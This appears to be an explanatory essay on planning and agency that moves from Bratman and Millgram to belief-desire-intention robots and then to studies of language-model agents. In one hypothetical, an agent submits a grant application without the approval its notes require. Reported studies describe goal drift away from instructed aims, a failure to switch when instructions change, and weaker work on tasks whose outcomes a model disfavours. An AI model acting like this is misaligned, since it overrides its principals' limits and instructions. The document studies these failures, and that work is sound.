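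Hinchman can also explain the case of the man who is about to join the cult, because the man's audience need not be the person he will actually become. The man addresses someone who still understands why he loved his parents. Stable plans also may not require a unified practical standpoint. An unwilling addict can carefully plan how to get his next supply even when he is so divided that his actions are not fully attributable to him. Hinchman thinks we can explain why the addict's intentions are stable without first showing that they express his practical standpoint.

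The main difficulty is that an imagined audience with the planner's present outlook will tend to approve of whatever she now approves of. Such an audience helps the researcher wait for her £100, but it doesn't help someone whose present outlook is the problem.

### When no policy foresaw the change

Millgram imagines a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. For years, the professor has taken his doctoral supervisor's advice, ignored outlandish rumours when making decisions, and kept politics out of his career. Then he loses the right to hold an academic post. His supervisor tells him things are bound to get better. He hears outlandish-sounding rumours about what is happening to Jews whom the authorities have arrested and "resettled". By all three of his policies, he should stay in Germany, but Millgram says he should drop them "like a hot potato".

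The example illustrates Millgram's general view that people, unlike other animals, can specialise several times. They learn the standards of a profession or some other way of life that is stable enough for plans to work, and later they may move to another in which those standards are useless. Someone might be a philosopher for some years, then a party journalist, then a media consultant. Millgram calls this segmented agency. Each segment has its own core policies about what counts as a reason, but normally no plan or policy connects one segment to the next. The segments belong to one life because one person lives through all of them.

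If this is right, the policies that unify a person during one part of her life can be a defect when she has to leave it. Millgram quotes a man whose father ran a business in one of the Baltic states that was doing well on military contracts before the Second World War. The father let chances to emigrate go by. He used to say "I'm the monkey," referring to a way of trapping monkeys with a banana in a cage. The monkey can put its open hand between the bars but can't pull its fist out while it holds the banana. Neither the father nor his wife survived the war.

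A defender of Bratman might reply that the professor could have had a higher-level policy of revising his other policies when they worked badly. He could then have replaced them one at a time while relying on the rest. Millgram agrees that people can often do this, but only when their remaining policies cover the kind of situation they are in. In his example, the professor's do not. A vague policy, such as stopping to look and listen in an emergency, would not be enough either, because the professor might not recognise the emergency, and in some emergencies stopping is the wrong thing to do.

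Each situation may well have some policy that would handle it, but it doesn't follow that a single policy would handle them all. Millgram adds that a person's policy for situations she had never thought about would be thoughtless. She may not even be able to understand such a policy in advance, because people in each way of life develop terms that outsiders don't grasp. Higher-level policies do work for routine changes. An employee can have a policy of being professional at the office and another for home, and switch between them on the way, but only because both places and the journey between them stay much the same.

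A more promising candidate is a commitment to something very general, such as protecting one's family. The professor could have had it all his life, and it would apply in circumstances he had never imagined. But he could not tell from it whether his family would be safer if he stayed or left. To judge that, he would have to take the rumours seriously, and he has a policy of ignoring them.

What the professor cares about may still help him where his policies do not. If he loves his children, he may become too frightened to go on dismissing what he hears, and he can act on that fear before he has worked out a new view of what counts as evidence. Millgram thinks responses such as frustration, boredom and disappointment show people that their standards have failed, though he admits he has no full account of how this works. The professor's love for his children may last from one segment to the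 next, so he need not start from nothing. People's concerns can also change in less dramatic cases. A philosopher may find that philosophy now bores him and leave it for reasons he would once have rejected.

The professor's case also shows that the remedies for temptation can be dangerous. A strong disposition not to reconsider would help the researcher wait for her £100, but it could keep the professor in Germany. So could a strong wish to govern himself over time, if it inclined him to continue as he had begun. The cases differ because the researcher could calculate on day 0 exactly how her preference would change, so she learns nothing when it does. The professor faces events he could not have foreseen when he adopted his policies. A sensible person would try to resist the changes of mind she had predicted and stay open to those prompted by something new. But she can't rely entirely on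 her existing policies when judging what is new, or she may dismiss the evidence against them, as the professor did.

Bratman does not hold that people must always keep to their plans, and he approvingly quotes Sartre's remark that an old project sometimes "collapses into the past" when a new one replaces it. He also claims to describe only one way of governing oneself. Millgram replies that this leaves the most impressive cases unexplained. If the professor abandons his policies and flees, he is thinking for himself more than he ever did while following them, but no policy of his guides the decision.

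Once he has decided to flee, he has to get visas, sell what he can, and bring his family to the port on the right day. He must remember each arrangement and keep wanting to leave until the ship sails. But he can do all this before he has settled whose advice to trust from now on, or what sort of life he wants when he arrives.

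## What must a machine have in order to plan?

A computer program can remember each arrangement and act on it on the right day. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to design programs around Bratman's theory. Earlier planning programs worked out a whole sequence of actions before carrying it out, on the assumption that nothing would change in the meantime. Bratman and colleagues wanted a machine that could cope with changes that happened while it was still reasoning about what to do, and in 1988 they specified the part that would do this reasoning. Computer scientists call such designs belief-desire-intention architectures, because the machine stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires.

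### A repair robot changes its plan

The machine has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions lead to which results. It keeps these separate from the plans it has adopted, so a robot might have recipes for a hundred repairs but intend to carry out only one.

A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in the adopted plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when something changes in the robot's surroundings. A filter then checks every option and rejects those that conflict with the adopted plans, unless they meet override conditions set by the designer. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and turns the best into intentions.

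Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so the means-end reasoner settles on replacing the tube, and Rosie sets off with a new one. There it finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up. The filter would normally reject this proposal because it conflicts with the plan to replace the tube. But turning a knob is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that the proposal triggers the override. Rosie deliberates, drops its intention to replace the tube, and turns up the contrast.

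Reconsidering a plan isn't always worthwhile. Suppose instead that Rosie finds it could repair the old tube. Repair would save £10, but comparing it with replacement would take time worth £20 on the next job. Although repair is the better option, Rosie would do better to fit the new tube without comparing the two.

No designer can prevent all such mistakes. If a robot deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, it would not need to deliberate, since it could adopt every option that triggered the override. The designer can only choose how easily options trigger it. A strict override saves time but makes Rosie miss some good options, while a lax one catches more of them but takes more time. Bratman and colleagues suggest that a machine might eventually adjust the override itself, if it detected that it was deliberating fruitlessly. It would then have something like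 a policy about its own reasoning, though not one about which desires to treat as reasons.

### When may a machine drop a goal?

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), used formal logic to define how committed an agent must be to what it intends. Their basic concept is a persistent goal. Apart from small differences in notation, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate it as follows:

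PGOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to bring about, such as a working display. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and □ means "always from now on". The first clause requires x to believe that p is not yet true, and the second requires x to have the goal that p be true later. The third makes the goal persistent by requiring x to keep it at least until x believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

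An agent intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of believing that it is about to do it and then immediately doing it. The belief condition rules out accidental success. If Rosie bumped into the terminal and accidentally turned up the contrast, Rosie would not have carried out an intention to turn it up.

The definition is too strict for goals that are only means to something else. Suppose Rosie has a persistent goal of replacing the tube, then gets the display working by turning up the contrast. Rosie believes neither that it has replaced the tube nor that it never will, so it must still replace the tube, even though the tube works. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) call this fanatical commitment and add a condition that also lets an agent drop a goal when its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

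Creel and colleagues discuss some stranger consequences that Munindar Singh found in 1992. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose an agent has the persistent goal that it rain, never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is always right when it believes that it is raining. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only by coming to believe that it is raining. So it will rain, even if the agent does nothing to cause it.

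Singh also showed that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. After ringing a bell, it believes that it has just rung it, so it cannot have the persistent goal of having just done so. Creel and colleagues solve this by including the expected result in the intention, so that the second ring is meant for whoever is in earshot by then. They deal with the rain example by assuming that an agent with a persistent goal will not put off acting on it forever, unless it gives up the goal as impossible. At some point, it must have a plan that it believes will achieve the goal. A rule about when to drop goals is not enough for planning, because something must also connect the goals to the agent's actions.

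The definition uses the same x throughout, so it assumes that one agent has the goal, forms the beliefs and acts. Levesque and colleagues also assume that x's beliefs are consistent, that its goals are consistent with one another and with those beliefs, and that x knows what it believes and wants. Such an agent already has much of what unity at a time requires. The logic describes how the agent would behave but doesn't explain how to build a machine that meets these assumptions.

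### What commitment is worth in a changing world

Researchers used a simulation called Tileworld to test whether machines benefit from sticking to their plans. An agent carries tiles around a grid and drops them into holes, while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to show that commitment could improve an agent's performance. Pollack repeated the test in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer version that gave the agent more to deliberate about. The agent had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape.

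Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick was the time the agent needed to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its current plan before finishing it, while the least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it detected.

More committed agents tended to score higher. The difference between the most and least committed agents was modest, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, an agent sometimes had time to complete every task, and scores varied widely. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

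As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank, though it never became a disadvantage. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. In a faster world, the agent loses more by deliberating, but it also has time for a smaller share of the available tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more.

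These results support Bratman's practical argument for stable plans, at least for a machine that needs time to think. They don't show that an agent should keep to a plan when reconsidering takes no time, because in Tileworld it always took some. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman suggests that designers may not have to worry about such cases. He defends people's habits of not reconsidering only for cases where they don't stop to deliberate, to avoid the charge of rule worship. He conjectures that a machine's designer may not need this limit, because the designer can compare the long-run results of different habits and build in the best one.

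### One plan store and one controller

Rosie has desires and a way of weighing options, but no policies about which desires to treat as reasons. The design has one store of adopted plans and one controller in place of a self. The controller consists of the processes that use the store and direct the robot's movements.

Suppose a designer gave Rosie two stores instead of one, each with its own filter. If one contained a plan to repair a display at ten o'clock and the other a plan to repair a printer across town at ten, each store would be consistent and neither filter would detect the conflict, but Rosie could not carry out both plans. Suppose next that two robots, each with its own controller, share a single store. If both read that the display needs a new tube, each will set off with one. They could avoid this by marking jobs as taken, but they would then be coordinating as separate agents,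 like the siblings who painted their father's house.

So this kind of planning needs some unity, but only in how the machine works. The machine has to check a new option against all the plans that might conflict with it, and it must not take the same step twice. It can do both without representing itself as one agent or caring about remaining one.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes later programs of this type, which take in observations, revise their beliefs, generate desires based on their beliefs and current intentions, and filter those desires into a consistent set of intentions. Most of these programs only select among plans that people wrote in advance. A language model can compose new plans, but Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers who build agents around such models increasingly treat separate beliefs, desires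 and intentions as unnecessary. If no part of a system is labelled "intentions", we have to find out what serves as its plan store and controller.

### Five candidates for the planner

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Software adds one of the likely words to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model therefore has only its current input to go on when it produces a word, which is why Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call it stateless.

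A run is one continuous use of a model on a growing text. A language-model agent is a larger system in which software runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model selects, and usually stores notes for later. The planner could be the weights, the character the model presents, a single run, a run together with its stored notes, or a team of runs.

| Candidate | Keeps the plan | Works out means | Filters options and reconsiders | Acts |
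|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | No, only general tendencies | Supply the know-how | No | No |
| Character | No, only aims and standards | No | Supplies standards | No |
| Single run | While the plan is in its text | Yes | Yes, using what is in its text | Yes, through tools |
| Run with stored notes | From one run to the next | Yes | Yes, using the notes it has loaded | Yes, through tools |
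| Team of runs | Yes, if members share notes | Yes, dividing the work | Only if members share what they find | Yes, in several places at once |

The weights are most like Rosie's library of recipes. They make it possible to work out how to write a grant application, but they contain no commitment to write any particular one. Thousands of runs can also use the same weights at once. One run may be preparing a bid for a contract while another prepares a rival bid. If the weights were the planner, they would intend each bid to beat the other, and nothing would be trying to resolve the conflict. Weights can still give rise to something like a policy if they produce a stable enough tendency, such as refusing a certain kind of request in every run.

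Developers also use training, or instructions at the start of the text, to give a model a character, such as a careful assistant with a name, a role and some rules. The two runs preparing rival bids may present the same character, so the character can't distinguish one plan from the other. But it can affect which considerations the system treats as reasons, which makes it more like a practical standpoint than a plan store. Rosie, by contrast, has plans but no policies about reasons.

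### Does a run plan before it writes?

A run can hold a plan by having it in its text. If the model has written "first draw up the budget, then ask for the signature", those words are part of the input for everything it writes next. It is harder to tell whether a model can also hold a plan it has not written down.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to write words that lead up to it. They argue that detecting the later word in the model's internal activity is not enough. If a model always continued the series 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could probably predict later numbers from its internal activity, but continuing the series takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for rhymes. Researchers may be able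 to read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at some point in the text. But that point counts as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activity there with activity from a run heading for another rhyme substantially redirects the model towards the other rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. Inside it, Hanna and Ameisen found features, or patterns of activity, that represented "accountant" before the model had written the article. Switching such features off made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right. In cases where models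 had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five improved performance sharply, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

Rhymed verse requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen recount a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line, and they influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, and the rest of the line usually suited it.

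Later results are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and its experiments changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models completing couplets often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. The methods may explain part of the difference. Pushing a model towards a word can show that it can prepare for that word, even if it rarely does so without the push. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning when they pushed the models towards particular words in prose, and the effect increased with model size. So the weaker results in small models don't show that larger ones would do as badly.

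The "rabbit" features served some of the functions of a plan, because they set an end and helped to select means to it. It is less clear that the model had settled on "rabbit". Features for "habit" were active at the same time, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Since a planner can't rationally intend two incompatible things, the two words look more like options than intentions at that stage. A model could still settle on one as it wrote the line, and the words already written would then make it harder to switch to the other.

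A secret commitment would have to last longer. Suppose someone asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 100, keep it secret and answer questions about it. If the model writes only "I have one", the text doesn't contain a number. The model's activity at that point could still represent one, as it represented "rabbit" before the line began, and the model could draw on that activity later. Because this activity depends only on the weights and the text so far, we could test for a commitment by restarting the game several times from the same point and asking for the number. If the answers differed, the model had not settled on a number, even if its replies within each game were consistent. It could avoid the problem by writing the number in private notes, if the software kept them for the next turn.

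### Planning with the plan in full view

Writing a plan down preserves it, but the plan may still be bad, or the agent may carry it out badly. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) checked for both kinds of failure. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden formal model of each task to check every action. In one kind of task, the agent had to assign work to servers and could use a server only if it had space. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution.

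In the offline version, the system had to write out a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online version, it acted step by step through tools, with separate commands for inspecting the situation and for changing it. Any action that broke the rules ended the attempt. Across 1,800 attempts with four models, the best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks offline, but none solved more than 40 per cent online.

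The online version was not inherently harder, since an agent could have asked for the task description, worked out a complete plan as in the offline version, and then carried it out step by step. Most online failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold, and the agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it. Rosie found the cheaper repair only because it looked at the terminal on arrival. An agent that doesn't look can't find such opportunities or discover that its next step has become impossible.

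The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, although they almost never called a solvable task impossible. Cohen and Levesque's definition lets an agent drop a goal that it believes it can't achieve, but an agent that hardly ever forms this belief will keep pursuing the goal until it runs out of time, or submit a plan that can't work. Some of the systems included a critic or a memory for reflecting on earlier attempts, but neither improved online performance, so adding a part called a critic does not guarantee that a system will reconsider when it should.

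These figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, and performance varied more between models than between methods. The test is more useful for showing that a system can have some of the abilities involved in planning without having others. It may be able to compose a valid plan without checking that the plan still fits the circumstances, and it may do both without being able to tell when no plan will work.

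### Stored notes and what is in view

After a language model's run ends, its text can guide later behaviour only if the software saves some of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans, but that a system which adds stored beliefs, desires and plans is a full-fledged planning agent. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program stores each character's observations as sentences, uses a language model to pick out the important and relevant ones, and has the model write a plan for the day. The program saves the plan in the same store and can revise it as things happen. One character started with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its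 plan.

Here the notes are the plan store, and the software loop and the model together are the controller. The planner need not have the same weights throughout. If the developers had replaced the model with a newer one two days before the party, and the new model had read the notes and continued the preparations, the same plan would have guided the character's behaviour before and after the change. In this respect, successive runs are like Ferrero's momentary planners, who can leave a plan for others to read. If the later runs also found the original goal in the notes and acted on it, they would not be helping by luck.

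But an agent can store a note without using it when it matters. Perrier and Bennett study this problem for the parts of an agent's identity, such as its name, role and rules. They distinguish between each part being active at some step during a period and all of them being active at the same step. If g and h mean that two different parts are active, and ◇ means "at some step in this period", then ◇(g ∧ h) implies ◇g ∧ ◇h, but not the reverse.

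The same applies to plans. Suppose an agent is helping the researcher with her grant application, and its notes contain a spending limit, a deadline and a rule that it must send nothing without her approval. It loads the spending limit when it draws up the budget. It loads the approval rule when she asks what its rules are, and answers correctly. On Friday it loads the deadline and submits the application without asking her. Each note has been loaded at some step, but the deadline and the approval rule have never been loaded together. A filter that checked only the loaded notes would have found no conflict.

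Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to measure this. The weak score is the share of periods in which each ingredient is active at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all are active at the same step. An agent that met the weak condition in nine of ten periods and the strong one in four would score 0.9 and 0.4. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one, so tests in which an agent states its rules one at a time may make it look more reliable than it is.

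Even a high strong score is not enough for planning. The agent might have all its notes together when it writes a summary but not when it submits the application an hour later. A note can also be in the text without affecting what the model does. To plan, the agent needs the relevant notes to be present when it decides and to affect the decision.

People don't keep all their plans in mind either, but the researcher would normally remember her policy about Sundays if a colleague suggested a Sunday meeting. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits of noticing problems, because they would get bogged down if they regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider their plans. In a language-model agent, much of this noticing depends on the software that searches the notes. Perrier and Bennett point out that retrieving more notes can make things worse if some of them compete.

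### When several runs share a plan

Two runs can start from the same notes. If both read that the party needs a cake, both may order one, just as the two robots both set off with a tube. Many systems deliberately divide a task among several runs, so they need a way to keep the runs working on the same plan.

Levesque and colleagues show why it isn't enough for each member of a team to intend to do its part. In their example, one driver leads another until the second knows the way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the second driver lives, he has to give up the intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off without a word. Even considerate drivers may misread each other. If the second driver pulls over because of engine trouble, the leader might drive on, thinking that the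 other man now knows the way.

Levesque and colleagues require that if a member of a jointly committed team discovers that the team has achieved its goal, or never can, that member must take on the new goal of making this known to the others. The others can then rely on hearing about it. Treating the team as a single agent and applying the definition of a persistent goal to what its members mutually believe would not be enough, because if one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, the team has no mutual belief that it can succeed and none that it can't.

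Giving every run in a team the same weights would not solve this problem. If one run finds that a supplier has closed, the others cannot use that information until it appears in their text. A shared file of notes can pass it on, but a run that has not read the latest entry is in the same position as the driver who misunderstands why the other has stopped.

Levesque and colleagues also prove that if both members of a team are the same agent, a joint persistent goal is just a persistent goal: JPG(x, x, p) ≡ PGOAL(x, p). An individual who discovers that a goal is impossible doesn't have to tell herself, because on their assumptions she already knows it by introspection. Successive runs of one language-model agent don't have this advantage. If Monday's run finds that the funding body has closed and stops without recording it, Tuesday's run may spend the day on the application. To avoid this,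 Monday's run has to leave a note, and Tuesday's run has to read it before starting work.

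## How coherent and stable are the policies of current AI agents?

Tuesday's run can learn from a note that the funding body has closed. But if Monday's run refuses to invent a figure for the budget, and every other run does too, whatever notes it has read, the agent behaves as though it has a policy against inventing figures. Researchers have tested how far current models and agents behave like this by measuring three things.

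Researchers have measured whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, so that if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. This bears on unity at a time, because a ranking settles which of two competing considerations wins. They have also measured whether a model behaves the same way when someone rewords a request or makes it part of a different task. This bears on whether there is a single practical standpoint, because attitudes that changed with every task would not settle where the agent stood. A third measure is whether an aim lasts through a long task, which bears on unity over time.

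An agent can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a model might rank outcomes perfectly consistently while writing a news article, then reverse that ranking while writing an essay. An agent might also keep one aim for a thousand steps and begin its next run with a different one.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The model had to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for numbers that would explain the counts. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

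P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices the researchers held back from the fitting, the choices fit one ranking well.

The predictions became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems of their own.

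One of their results shows why such a ranking is not enough for unity over time. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. A hyperbolic discounting formula fitted its choices closely, while one with a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The researcher who planned to wait for £100 and then preferred £50 on day 10 was also discounting hyperbolically, though her choices on any one day were consistent. GPT-4o never had to wait for the money, so the test couldn't show whether it would change its mind too.

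It is also unclear whether a model's preference ranking affects what it does when nobody is asking it to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and was told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models that didn't know about the prize judged which piece was better. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

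The models had room to improve, since the pieces they wrote when urged to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time against pieces written without the urging. This makes it harder to explain their behaviour as a policy of doing good work, like that of a conscientious translator who works equally hard whichever charity gets the prize money. A model with that policy should not have needed urging. The prize could also make a difference. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the pieces won only 40.5 per cent of the time against pieces written for no prize. It therefore seems safer to compare the fitted ranking to a set of desires than to a set of intentions, because it predicts what the model will pick when offered a choice, but the model hasn't committed itself to bringing anything about.

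### The same question in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when the wording and language changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They gave five models pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model reasoned about the question within the task before choosing. They presented each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

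The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Extreme outcomes such as nuclear war helped to keep this figure high, because they hardly changed rank. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the strength of preferences varied more than their order. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For example, a model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in a school essay might value it almost five times as much in a Reddit post.

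Some of the changes were on matters where people would especially want a settled policy. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked models which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of the comparisons tested, while rewording did so in 10 per cent. So even if Mazeika and colleagues are right that wording matters little, the preferences they measured may depend partly on the setting in which they asked. Asking a question with no surrounding task doesn't avoid the problem,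 because in the test with 50 outcomes the bare question produced some of the most unusual rankings.

Perhaps the models' preferences never changed and they were only writing what suited the task. A person would also argue differently in a school essay and a Reddit post. The video script required the model to write in the first person as the user, so it may have been guessing what the user would say. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. But the distinction may not matter to someone relying on a policy. If the researcher tells an agent never to submit anything without her approval, she needs it to comply whether it is writing an email or filling in a form.

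Some sensitivity to context is desirable. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for particular features when they choose between options. The larger models generally gave meaningful values, but these changed with information about the user, as a good travel agent's recommendations would. The values also changed for undesirable reasons, such as how positively the prompt described a feature and, in some cases, which option came first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test. The models read a description of what someone wanted in a flight, a flat or a hotel room, and then answered several types of question about the options. Consistent answers would all fit a single dollar value for each option, but the models' answers did not.

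Models that fit a single ranking better may not be more stable across contexts. Larger models fitted a single ranking better in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, but in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the smallest model changed least with context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most.

### Does an aim last through a long task?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two aims required different stocks. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other aim, though none ordered it to switch. The researchers compared the share of available money the agent invested in line with its aim when it faced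 this pressure and when it did not. They measured drift as the difference, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent was a drift of 0.2.

The agents tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when their instructions were simply to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were to minimise emissions. It almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have been reasonable. A fund manager given a one-line instruction, who then hears from unhappy pension funds, might well conclude that her employer wants her to strike a balance.

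That excuse is less plausible in a harder version of the test. The agent first had to pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions later, and then recognise when to switch back. Most agents did worse afterwards the longer they had pursued profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. Failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks for the other agents too.

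To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single word or word fragment. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift then increased with the number of replaced replies. They suggest that an agent tends to continue whatever pattern its earlier replies follow, but they regard the evidence as only suggestive.

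Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With strongly worded instructions, these models kept to the profit goal under the same kind of pressure for all 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Several continued its drift even though their input still included the original instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Taking over had a different effect in a similar experiment set in a simulated emergency room, so the effect probably depends on the task.

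Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions after 15 quarters, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profits, while the version that reasons at length before acting was much better at switching. The standard version would have done very well on a test that measured only whether an agent kept its first aim. But an intention is stable in Bratman's sense only if the agent also gives it up when there is good cause, and new instructions are good cause for an agent that had the aim only because of its instructions. An agent's tendency to continue whatever its transcript contains may therefore make it keep its aim in one test and drift in another.

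### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Longer reasoning does not always make conduct steadier. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance.

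Suppose an agent has to put all of a fund into low-emission stocks, and we run it 25 times from the same starting point. It invests the whole fund correctly in 18 runs, half of it in four and none in three. On average it invests 0.8 of the fund correctly, which is 0.2 too little, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.12, which is 75 per cent of the total error of 0.16. Another agent might invest 0.6 of the fund correctly in every run. Its error would also be 0.16, but all of it would come from bias, so we could predict what it would do next time even though it would be wrong every time.

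Hägele and colleagues varied this formula slightly between tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

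Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this prediction only for tasks like theirs, which had clear right answers. They acknowledge that bias could dominate as a model improves if developers train it towards the wrong objective. Variance's share of the error also doesn't measure how often a model fails. A squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0003 would again give 75 per cent, even though the agent was almost always right.

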